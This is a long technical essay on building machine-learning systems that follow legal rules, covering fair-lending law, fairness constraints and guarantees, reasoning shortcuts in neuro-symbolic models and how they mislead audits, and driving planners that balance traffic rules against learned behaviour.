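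The change took effect on July 21, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). It does not affect state laws or the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015. That act covers mortgages and other loans secured by homes, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

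The courts may still decide otherwise. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two findings on other grounds. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

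Even under the old effects test, a lender could keep a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need that less unequal means could not reasonably meet as well. Checking this requires comparing the model with the alternatives the lender could have used, so a four-fifths constraint, or any other formula about a single model's approval rates, is not enough. An engineer could instead train models with different constraint weights and record the accuracy and approval ratio of each. If one model had a ratio of 0.82 and nearly the same accuracy as another at 0.70, the second would be hard to justify.

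### Sensitive data in the European Union

To enforce a group constraint, an engineer needs to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The restriction would therefore affect a constraint on race much more than one on gender.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026 and now in force, amends the EU's AI Act. It adds Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers may do this only if synthetic or anonymized data would be insufficient, and they must limit re-use of the data, secure it, and delete it once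 they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers other AI systems and the organizations that deploy them.

Civil society groups feared that the extension would broaden data collection and harm fundamental rights, while legislators considered reducing bias a public interest comparable to data protection, as Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had supported a narrower version that would allow such processing only where it is strictly necessary and the risk from bias is serious enough, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*.

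According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the main obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as credit scoring apply only from December 2, 2027. Once a lender has deleted protected attributes as required, it can't measure whether the approval ratio has changed since training, so it may need to collect them again for each check.

### Training on a protected attribute

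A group constraint uses protected attributes during training to make a network's results more equal across groups. A lender can leave sex out of the network's inputs, so that applicants with identical files always get the same answer. But training under the constraint still selects the weights partly for their effect on women and men. The main legal difficulty is whether that counts as treating people differently because of sex.

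The CFPB argues that to avoid disparate-impact claims, lenders have to analyze results by race or sex and may then change policies because of those results. The agency says this can lead to deliberate balancing between groups, which raises constitutional concerns. It also worries that lenders who cannot predict how new methods will affect each group will avoid them, even when those methods could expand credit.

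Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders balancing in this way. They also argued that credit differs from university admission because applicants don't compete for a fixed number of places. They considered a ban on intentional discrimination insufficient because intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision. This last point seems particularly strong for neural networks, which can learn to disadvantage a group through a combination of neutral features without anyone at the bank intending it.

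The new wording on proxies could also complicate fairness training. Suppose a penalty on approval rates leads the network to give more weight to rent payments because this raises approvals for one group. If rent payments also predict repayment, the lender has a good business reason to use them. A rejected applicant from another group could still argue that the lender applied a neutral criterion to favor people by race, and the rule does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

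Counterfactual fairness can conflict with equal treatment more directly. In the income example, one way to pass the test is to approve women who earn at least 42 and men who earn at least 47. A woman and a man who both earn 45 then get different answers, although their files differ only in sex. Without sex as an input, the network would have to give the same answer at 42 and 47, at 47 and 52, and so on, which would make income nearly useless. Kusner and colleagues would see the two cutoffs as correcting for an unfair difference in pay, but a court applying a ban on disparate treatment could see them as sex discrimination.

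US lenders often don't know an applicant's race and estimate it from other information, with some errors. Suppose two racial groups of equal size have approval rates of 42% and 60%, and the estimate is wrong for a fifth of each group. The measured rates are then 45.6% and 56.4%, a ratio of 0.81, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths test although the true ratio is 0.70. A few commenters on the proposed rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep using such estimates to check their compliance, but the agency declined to add this to the rule.

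### When the applicants change

A model that met a group constraint in training can break it when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men everywhere, 60% of women in cities and 30% of women in the countryside. If 80% of the women who apply at its branches live in cities, it approves 54% of them, and the ratio of women's to men's approval rates is 0.90. If only 40% of the women who apply online live in cities, it approves 42% of them, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

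Ding, Hardt and colleagues found a similar problem with census data in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They trained models to predict income in one US state and tested them in others, where accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably. A model adjusted to meet a fairness criterion in one state did not necessarily meet it in others. Heilmann and colleagues tested their LTN only on held-out people from the datasets used to train it, and plan to use Ding and colleagues' newer data.

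Seldonian algorithms give a guarantee for the finished model instead of relying on the constraint in training. The engineer sets aside part of the data, trains a candidate model on the rest, and uses the held-out part to calculate an upper confidence bound on how much the model violates the constraint. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

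Suppose a candidate model approves 50% of women and 60% of men in the held-out data. The four-fifths excess is 0.48 − 0.50 = −0.02, which is within the limit. But with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% upper bound is about +0.013, so the algorithm rejects the model. At the same approval rates, the algorithm would need about 2,730 people in each group to accept the model. Rejecting a model when the data are inconclusive is a sensible default for a legal rule, although a lender with few applicants from one group may never get a model.

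The basic guarantee assumes that future applicants come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues relax this assumption in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). Their method, Shifty, allows the proportions of certain groups to change but assumes that people within each group stay the same on average. The engineer must provide the new proportions or a range for them.

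The online lender can do this calculation by reweighting the branch data. Each city customer gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each rural customer a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The reweighted approval rate for women is 42%, so the lender discovers the problem before launching the website. If it knows only that between 40% and 70% of online customers will live in cities, it has to pass at every value in that range, including 40%. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 1,000 women, 200 of them rural, gives only about as much precision as 500 equally weighted women.

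Giguere and colleagues used records of university entrance exams and later student success to test a version based on Student's t-test. Its models avoided unfair bias after the group proportions changed, whereas existing methods did not. The t-test makes the guarantee approximate for small samples. The method also assumes that people within each group stay the same, which is a larger concern for a lender. If the website attracts rural women with lower incomes than those who visit a branch, the reweighted figure of 42% is too optimistic.

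Counterfactual fairness is less sensitive to the mix of applicants, because a model that treats every person and their counterfactual alike will do so whatever the mix. But it depends on the causal relations staying the same. If the pay gap in the income example grew from 5 to 8, the cutoffs of 42 for women and 47 for men would no longer match. A man who earns 48 would get a loan, but his counterfactual, a woman who earns 40, would not.

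## How a model can obey the formula and misread the facts

The layers and solvers that guarantee a lawful decision all rely on the network's reading of the facts. Ideally, the network would learn to read the facts from labels, but labeling every pedestrian and traffic light in hours of video takes far more work than recording whether the driver stopped. Engineers therefore often train on the decisions alone and rely on the rules to determine what concepts such as "pedestrian" mean, but the rules may be too weak to do this.

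*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still stops for pedestrians, so every decision in training is right and the loss is as low as it can be. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the model reaches the right decisions through the wrong concepts.

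An ambulance service then reuses the network with a rule that lets its vehicles pass red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance applies its rules correctly to that output and drives on.

The same thing can happen to a lender. Suppose it approves applicants who are both creditworthy and verified, and trains a network to recognize the two concepts using only lawful past decisions. The network could swap the concepts, labeling a forged passport as poor credit and vice versa, and still get every decision right. If the bank then used the "verified" output to open savings accounts, it would open one for anyone with good credit and a forged passport. Renormalizing the output would not help, because the formula is already satisfied.

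*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a recent overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), points out that shortcuts do no harm where only the decisions matter. That may be true of a car whose rules never change, but legislatures add exceptions to laws, and people ask for the reasons behind a decision. Applying a new exception and explaining a decision both depend on the model having learned the right concepts.

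### Counting the shortcuts

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues also shows how to count the possible shortcuts. Write g for the actual facts of a case, α(g) for the facts as the network reports them, and β for the function that turns facts into the decision the rules require. The number of mappings α that give perfect decisions in training is

Σ over all α of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data},

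where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One of these mappings is the intended one, α(g) = g. The others are reasoning shortcuts.

Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible situations. A mapping gives each situation one of four readings, so there are 4⁴ = 256 mappings. The table shows which readings lead to the right decision when all four situations occur in the data. The last column adds a second task, in which a vehicle on an emergency call must stop only for pedestrians. The same reading has to work for both tasks.

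| Actual situation | Readings that work for the ordinary rule | Readings that work for both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | clear road | clear road |
| Red light only | red light, pedestrian, or both | red light |
| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian, or both | pedestrian, or both |
| Red light and pedestrian | red light, pedestrian, or both | pedestrian, or both |

Multiplying the options gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings for the ordinary rule and 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 when the emergency task is added. Under the three remaining shortcuts, the model never misses a pedestrian and misidentifies the light only when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither task.

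In general, M situations that lead to the same decision contribute a factor of M^M. If cyclists become a third reason to stop, seven of the eight situations lead to "stop" and the count rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

The count does not measure how likely a network is to learn a shortcut, because some mappings are easier to learn than others. It also assumes that the network reads every image of a given situation the same way. In practice, a network can spread its probability over several mappings, so even two perfect mappings allow infinitely many mixtures.

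### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. The two-concept example shows how much each can matter.

The rule is ambiguous because its "or" means that either a red light or a pedestrian meets the condition. An engineer cannot change traffic law but can add background knowledge, such as the fact that a light is never red and green at once. Then, if the network recognizes green lights reliably, it can no longer report a red light when a pedestrian crosses while the light is green.

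Complete data are not enough to single out the correct mapping, since they still allow 27. If the training set never shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the number rises to 36, and nine of the 36 map that combination to a clear road.

The objective could also require a second network to reconstruct the image from the concepts. Each situation would then need its own reading, which leaves six mappings, including the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians. Reconstruction works for handwritten digits, but Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, consider it impractical for street scenes, where software would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background.

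The architecture has the largest effect here. If one network receives only the traffic light and another receives only the rest of the road, only the intended mapping remains. But the system must first find the traffic light in the image, and it can make mistakes there too.

In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained some models to predict whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, and others to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination. They used three methods (semantic loss, an LTN and DeepProbLog) and kept training until they had 30 models with nearly perfect predictions for each. All the models for the bits had learned shortcuts, as had between 83% and 100% of those for the digits, depending on the method. No models learned shortcuts when the network had to process each bit or digit separately. The choice of logic matters little because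 all three methods give the same decision once the network assigns full confidence to its readings.

### Scores on driving data

BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images with labels for four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and for 21 concepts that explain them. Marconato and colleagues used it to train DeepProbLog, which guarantees that the actions follow the rules given the concepts. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs. The entropy term rewards the network for using all the concept values instead of a few.

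| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

An engineer who chose the version with the highest action score would get one of the two that recognized concepts worst. For some actions, the version trained on action labels had reduced all combinations of facts to a single one. The concept score stayed near 60 even with concept labels, so the concepts are hard to recognize regardless. The 21-point gap between 39.4 and 60.5 is therefore a better measure of the harm from shortcuts than the distance from 100.

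The labels can also omit facts that are visible in the image. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows two BDD-OIA images of people crossing the street. Annotators used the label "pedestrian" only for the image in which the pedestrians were the reason to stop. In the other, the light was red, and they left the pedestrians out. A network trained on such labels could learn to report no pedestrians at red lights, which would be especially dangerous in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through them. For a legal rule, a label has to record whether the fact was present, whatever the reason for the decision.

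### More labels or more tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the two-concept example, labeling pedestrians in every image leaves four mappings, the same number as the emergency task leaves. Labeling red lights as well leaves only the intended mapping.

Labeling only some of the concepts can help much less. In one digit test, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, chosen so that a network could swap even and odd digits and still get every sum right. Without digit labels, concept scores were near zero. Labels for some of the digits raised them to 21.5% with semantic loss and had no effect with DeepProbLog or LTNs. Adding the entropy term raised the scores to 88% with DeepProbLog and 99% with LTNs, but only to 42% with semantic loss.

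In the worst case, a very flexible network needs labels for every combination of facts. Large pretrained models could supply these labels cheaply, but the overview warns that such models get even basic concepts wrong. The evidence it cites dates from 2025, and current models probably do better.

Training on several tasks requires labels for each task but not for the concepts. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0% when it learned only to add digits, 37.6% when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8% when it learned both.

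Some combinations of tasks still leave shortcuts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues discusses a training set with two pairs of digits, (4, 5) and (3, 2). Asking for the sum and for whether the first digit is larger leaves a shortcut. Asking for the sum and the product also leaves one, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 gets both sums and both products correct, so the overview isn't quite right that this combination leaves none. Asking all three questions would leave no shortcut.

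Legal exceptions are a good source of extra tasks because they often separate facts that the main rule treats alike. For example, the emergency rule separates red lights from pedestrians. The engineer still needs records of decisions made under the exception, and these may be rare.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs only a few labeled examples. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Averaging the embeddings of the labeled examples of a concept gives that concept's prototype. The probability that a new image x shows concept c depends on how close its embedding z is to the prototype m_c:

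p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_k‖²),

where the sum runs over all the mutually exclusive concepts k. When training on the rules changes an embedding, prototypes that are already close have more influence on the change. An image that resembles the labeled pedestrians therefore tends to stay with them, even if another reading would satisfy the rules equally well.

On the digit test with 16 pairs, using one labeled image per digit as a prototype raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network that first trained on the same images and many altered copies of them reached 0.55, so the prototypes helped a lot beyond the labels alone. On a task with colored shapes, the ordinary network reached 0.91 and the prototypes 0.94, so most of the gain on that task came from having labels. Leaving one concept without an example lowered the prototypes'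 score from 0.94 to 0.65.

The driving results were much weaker. With 126 labeled images, the concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but it varied so much between runs that the gain could be due to chance. (The baseline of 0.08 is far below the 39.4% in the 2023 paper, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.) Collapse, the share of possible concept values that a model never uses, fell from 0.82 to 0.35. This is a clearer improvement, but it shows only that the readings became more varied, since even a model that swaps red lights and pedestrians has no collapse.

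Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labeling every image, if images of the same concept form a cluster. The pedestrian labels in BDD-OIA probably violate this condition, because similar images of people crossing can have different labels.

### Testing whether the rules determine the concepts

An engineer can also look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this as a puzzle in which each network output must be given a concept name without breaking a rule. Their program checks that the intended assignment obeys the rules, then excludes it and searches for another that also obeys them. If none exists, the rules determine the concepts.

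For example, suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy these rules. Asking a person what the first output means leaves two possible assignments, and asking about the second leaves one.

A quicker check is to swap two concepts and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but there can be one even when every swap breaks a rule. For example, suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 does not.

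Takemura and colleagues capped their search at 10,000 alternative assignments, and for the BDD-OIA rules the program reached that cap in about half a second. They then removed the alternatives by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. They had to do this for all 21 outputs, which amounted to specifying every concept by hand. Their test used only a few artificial examples, and the full dataset might exclude some of the alternatives. The repair method also doesn't look for the smallest set of outputs to fix. Even so, the driving rules seem to do very little to determine what the concepts mean. The repair failed altogether on a similar set of simulated driving scenes.

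Requiring every concept to belong to exactly one output removed all the shortcuts in two of the eight tasks tested, but left at least 10,000 for BDD-OIA. *Differentiable logic programming to mitigate reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic systems*, a 2026 paper by Takemura and Inoue, uses this kind of one-to-one requirement to reduce shortcuts in training. The requirement should stop a network from merging pedestrians and red lights into one concept, but it cannot stop the network from swapping the two, because a swap is also one-to-one.

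Takemura and colleagues also prove that checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every set of rules. The check was quick in their tests, and it needs so little computation compared with training that there is little reason to skip it.

### Models that signal doubt

If some shortcuts remain, a model can still show which concepts it cannot identify reliably. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a method called bears, which trains five to ten networks to make correct decisions while rewarding them for reading the facts differently. Some might label a pedestrian as a red light, and others a red light as a pedestrian. Their average prediction is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, which all the networks label the same way.

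A single network usually cannot express this kind of doubt, because most designs treat the concepts as independent. If a model cannot learn from the training data to tell pedestrians from red lights, then for an image of a pedestrian with no traffic light it should give a probability of 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". A network with independent outputs can only set each concept to 0.5, which also gives a probability of 0.25 to a clear road, and so to the car driving on. Training penalizes this, which pushes the network toward confidence in one reading, even if that reading is wrong.

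A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model to avoid the problem. The model fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. In the experiments the overview cites, NeSyDM's probabilities were at least as reliable as those from the bears method.

Signs of uncertainty also help an engineer decide what to label. Removing shortcuts probably takes fewer labels when people label the concepts on which the networks disagree most, rather than concepts chosen at random or by a single network's confidence. Once the model is in use, a lender can send an uncertain file to its staff, but a self-driving car has to act at once and should probably treat a possible pedestrian as a real one. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same misreading.

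### What an audit can miss

A neuro-symbolic model can record which rule it applied and to which facts. This is a major attraction for legal uses, but reasoning shortcuts make that record unreliable. When a car with the shortcut stops for a pedestrian, its log records a red light as the reason. The rule is real and applies to the recorded fact, and stopping was correct, but there was no red light. A lender whose network has swapped its two concepts would tell applicants with poor credit that their passports had failed the check.

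Breaches can also disappear from the log. Suppose the ambulance passes 100 crossings on emergency calls, and ten of them have a pedestrian in the road. The network reports all ten pedestrians as red lights, and the ambulance stops for none. Its log contains no pedestrians, so an auditor who relies on it will conclude that the duty to stop never applied, when in fact the ambulance breached it all ten times.

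Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that a car always stops when the network's "pedestrian" output is true does not show that the output detects pedestrians.

An auditor therefore needs evidence about the facts from outside the model, such as labels from people who view a sample of the images without seeing the log. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians still reads an image correctly when the image shows both or neither, so the sample needs images of pedestrians at a green light and images of an empty road at a red light. Checking only whether the car stopped would not distinguish the 27 mappings, because the car stops in the same places under all of them.

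## Changing the weight of the rules from case to case

A fixed weight λ gives a rule the same influence on every case. Some models instead adjust the balance between rules and learned behavior for each case during use. Most of this work is about driving, where rules and learning tend to fail in different situations. A planner, the software that chooses a car's path, can handle familiar traffic smoothly if it is trained on human driving, but it may behave erratically in a new city. A rule-based planner is more consistent across cities but responds less well to other drivers.

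### Adding rules and evidence as counts

Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, run a rule-based planner and a learned planner side by side. Both assess the same candidate paths for the next three seconds. The rule-based planner uses seven rules, from most to least important:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay within the drivable area.
3. Follow traffic lights.
4. Keep to the speed limit.
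5. Make progress.
6. Stay near the planned route.
7. Stay aligned with the planned route.

As in a rulebook, the more important rules take priority. Each candidate path k gets a score R_k for how well it follows the ranked rules. RuleFuser converts the scores into shares that sum to 1,

p_k = exp(R_k/ζ) / Σ exp(R_j/ζ),

where the sum runs over all candidate paths j, and a smaller ζ gives the best path a larger share. It then multiplies each share by N_prior, a number the engineer picks. The results are prior counts, as if the rule-based planner had already watched N_prior drivers choose among these paths.

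The learned planner estimates how many training examples support each path. Because no two traffic scenes are identical, a network turns the scene and the path into a short list of numbers, and a density model called a normalizing flow calculates how common similar lists are in the training data. Multiplying this density by the size of the training set gives the evidence n_k. The total density is always 1, so a model that assigns high density to familiar scenes can assign little to unfamiliar ones. Training therefore needs only ordinary driving records, without examples of unfamiliar scenes.

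RuleFuser adds the two numbers for each path,

total_k = N_prior × p_k + n_k,

and the car takes the path with the highest total. This is the standard Bayesian way to update a prior with counts.

Suppose path A obeys every rule, path B slightly exceeds the speed limit, as most local drivers do, and path C cuts a corner over the curb. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, with ζ = 1 and N_prior = 100.

| Path | Prior count | Evidence, familiar scene | Total, familiar scene | Evidence, unfamiliar scene | Total, unfamiliar scene |
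|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lawful | 67 | 60 | 127 | 6 | 73 |
| B, speeding | 24 | 240 | 264 | 24 | 48 |
| C, over the curb | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The evidence favors B over A by four to one in both scenes, but the car takes B only in the familiar one. The rules supply 100 of the 400 counts in the familiar scene and 100 of the 130 in the unfamiliar one. The car switches to B when the total evidence reaches about 70. The engineer can raise that threshold to about 140 without retraining by doubling N_prior.

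This means that data can override a legal rule in familiar cases. The car speeds in the familiar scene because many drivers in the training data did. The lender would have the same problem with its 50 unverified applicants, of whom it approved 40. If the identity rule puts all its prior counts on "refuse", the model refuses such applicants only when N_prior is above 30, which matches the earlier threshold of λ = 0.6 for 50 records. With N_prior = 20, it approves them, by 40 counts to 30. It would still refuse an applicant whose file resembled few past ones, with a tenth of the evidence, by 21 counts to 4, so the lender would follow the law only for unusual applicants.

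An engineer could avoid this by removing unlawful paths before adding the counts. Path A would then win in both scenes, and the evidence would affect only the choice among lawful paths. The system would still need the ranking of the rules for emergencies in which no path is lawful.

### Boston and Singapore

Patrikar and colleagues tested RuleFuser on nuPlan, a collection of real driving records. They trained it on data from either Boston or Singapore, then tested it on new scenes from both cities. Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore, and the roads and traffic density also differ. For each training city, they tried 15 values of N_prior and reported the one that was safest on that city's validation data.

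The safety score is 0 if a plan neither causes a collision nor leaves the road, 33 if it only leaves the road, 67 if it only causes a collision, and 100 if it does both. Lower is therefore better, and the table shows averages. Displacement is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took.

| Trained in → tested in | Planner | Safety score | Collisions | Off road | Displacement |
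|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Boston | Learned | 0.55 | 0.76% | 0.10% | 0.41 m |
| | Rules | 0.76 | 1.12% | 0.03% | 1.04 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.51 | 0.74% | 0.05% | 0.70 m |
| Boston → Singapore | Learned | 0.55 | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.76 m |
| | Rules | 0.25 | 0.36% | 0.01% | 1.08 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.23 | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.96 m |
| Singapore → Singapore | Learned | 0.31 | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.44 m |
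| | Rules | 0.25 | 0.36% | 0.01% | 1.08 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.20 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.80 m |
| Singapore → Boston | Learned | 0.75 | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.57 m |
| | Rules | 0.76 | 1.12% | 0.03% | 1.04 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.61 | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.85 m |

When the learned planner moved from Boston to Singapore, combining it with the rules in RuleFuser cut the safety score (lower is better) from 0.55 to 0.23. The rules alone reached 0.25, so the combination improved little on them. When the planner moved from Singapore to Boston, the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.61, but RuleFuser was clearly better than either the learned planner or the rules alone.

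In Boston, the rule-based planner collided more often than the learned planner, even when the learned planner had been trained in Singapore. Patrikar and colleagues had expected the rule-based planner to be safer everywhere. It assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed, and when a recorded car behind it was speeding up, it sometimes moved forward too slowly and the car ran into it. Boston scenes also had about 11 other vehicles on average, compared with three in Singapore.

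Some of those collisions might not happen on a real road, because the driver behind could brake. The tests were open-loop, meaning the software compared each plan with a recording in which nobody reacts to the car. A closed-loop test lets the car follow its plan in a simulator and plan again from wherever it ends up, so small errors can also build up. Patrikar and colleagues left such tests to future work.

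Imitation got worse by more than they suggest. In the new cities, displacement rose from 0.76 to 0.96 meters and from 0.57 to 0.85. It rose even more in the training cities, where the method is supposed to rely on the learned planner. Choosing N_prior for safety probably gave the rules a lot of weight everywhere.

The density model also detected the move from Singapore to Boston less well than the reverse. Average evidence fell by two thirds when the planner trained in Boston was used in Singapore, but by only a fifth when the planner trained in Singapore was used in Boston, even though the traffic was on the other side of the road. The smaller drop is partly reasonable, since following a straight lane is much the same in both cities.

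The best evidence for changing the weight from case to case is that RuleFuser was safer than a fixed mixture of the two planners, with similar displacement, across the test scenes from both cities. But the safety score covers only the first two of the seven rules, which are to avoid collisions and stay on the road, so a planner could run every red light and still get a perfect score.

Newer learned planners still have trouble with the same move from Boston to Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner called SparseDrive in Boston, where its collision rate was 0.01%. In three districts of Singapore, the rate was between 0.10% and 0.51%. Adapting the model during use, without giving more weight to any rules, lowered these rates to between 0.06% and 0.47%.

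### Predicting people who break the rules

*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic rules to predict where other road users will go. An existing network proposes six paths for a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle over the next six seconds and gives each a probability. The paper's system, TraCS, then adjusts the probabilities according to how well each path follows the rules.

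A language model turns an English description of the rules into a program. A second language model checks whether the program matches the description, and a compiler checks that it can run. If either check fails, the first model tries again using the feedback. For example, one description requires cyclists to use a bike lane if one is within 5 meters, unless they are at an intersection. In the program, a path satisfies this rule if the person is not a cyclist, is at least 5 meters from the nearest bike lane, is in the bike lane, or is at an intersection.

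GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 translated all seven descriptions correctly at the first attempt. Qwen3 27B, a smaller model, translated two correctly at first and six after revisions. Gemma 4 31B's seven programs all passed the checks, but only six were correct. The descriptions are also much cruder than traffic law. One limits pedestrians to 5 km/h, a rule that joggers would break, and the judge cannot catch this problem because it compares the program only with the description.

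For each point on a path, the program calculates the probability that the rules hold, using the same weighted counting as semantic loss. TraCS takes the geometric mean along the path, so one serious breach lowers the result a lot, and scales the six results to sum to 1. The new probabilities are then proportional to

old probability × (compliance share)^w,

where w is 1 if TraCS applies the rules and 0 if it ignores them. Suppose, with only two candidate paths, the network gives a pedestrian a 0.6 probability of crossing mid-block and 0.4 of walking on to the crosswalk, and the compliance shares are 0.2 and 0.8. With w = 1, the probability of crossing mid-block falls to 0.27. With w = 0, it stays at 0.6.

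A small trust network determines whether to apply the rules in each scene. Kohaut and colleagues train it on the weight that would have brought the prediction closest to the path the person took. If a pedestrian crossed mid-block, the best weight is zero. The network therefore learns to switch the rules off where people tend to disobey them and where the program describes the rules poorly.

The TraCS experiments used three prediction networks and nearly 25,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded traffic. The error measure combines the distance from the true path with a penalty for low confidence. It averaged about 2.1 without the rules, and the table shows how much it changed when they were added.

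| Use of the rules | DeMo | Polaris | QCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | +0.031 | +0.084 | +0.009 |
| Switched by the trust network | −0.004 | −0.006 | −0.005 |
| Same switching, compliance scores shuffled between scenes | +0.015 | +0.025 | +0.004 |
| Perfect switching, with hindsight | −0.081 | −0.120 | −0.043 |

Always applying the rules made the predictions worse. The trust network reduced the error by 0.2% to 0.3%, which is 5% to 11% of the reduction that perfect switching would have achieved. Shuffled scores made the predictions worse, so the small gain comes from the content of the rules. The gain was larger for some groups, up to 2.1% for pedestrians and 1.7% for buses. In the tenth of scenes where the original predictions were worst, the gain was 9 to 19 times the average.

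### The car's own conduct

Switching a rule off is right when the model is predicting other people's behavior, because the prediction should match what they do, whether or not it is lawful. On a street where pedestrians often cross mid-block, a car that predicts they will use the crosswalk is more likely to hit someone.

The same method would be wrong for choosing the car's own path, because the training target would then come from human drivers, and the trust network would learn to switch off the speed limit on roads where they speed. If the network were trained on the lender's past decisions, it would also switch off the identity rule for unverified applicants, and the lender would approve all 50. The lender would then be breaking the rule, even though it is still in the software.

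Uncertainty about a vehicle's abilities is a better reason to change how a rule applies. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) built a system for a drone that must follow rules such as no-fly zones. A network learns from test flights how far the drone tends to stray from its intended position at different speeds, headings and controller settings. The system then averages the probability of compliance over all the positions where the drone might be.

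Suppose a planned path passes 20 centimeters from a forbidden zone and the position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. The chance of entering the zone at that point is about 2%. If flying faster doubles the error, the chance rises to 16%, so the drone should slow down or keep farther away. More doubt about position leads to more caution, whereas doubt about a rule in TraCS removes caution. The path planner still weighs compliance against time and energy, so a large enough saving could outweigh a small risk of a breach.

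The law can also give a reason to change priorities. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for planners with ranked rules, gives the example of an on-duty ambulance, which may temporarily drive against the flow of traffic. That exception depends on facts about the vehicle and the call, so it belongs in the formula. *ScenicRules* also proposes reordering groups of rules to match which recorded paths people prefer. This is riskier for legal rules, because people may prefer a quick journey to a lawful one.

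### Newer planners

Researchers disagree about which planner should take over in an unusual situation. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) follows RuleFuser in shifting weight toward a rule-based planner when uncertainty is high. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead hands control to a learned planner, but only when every rule-based proposal scores zero because it would crash, leave the road or make no progress.

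*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also uses the learned planner mainly for unusual situations. The learned planner was in control 6.7% of the time in an ordinary intersection scene and 43.3% of the time in a scene with an illegally parked vehicle to overtake. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, would stay stuck behind the vehicle because its software cannot change lanes. Traffic law often lets a driver go around an obstacle, so giving control to the learned planner in such a case does not necessarily break the law.

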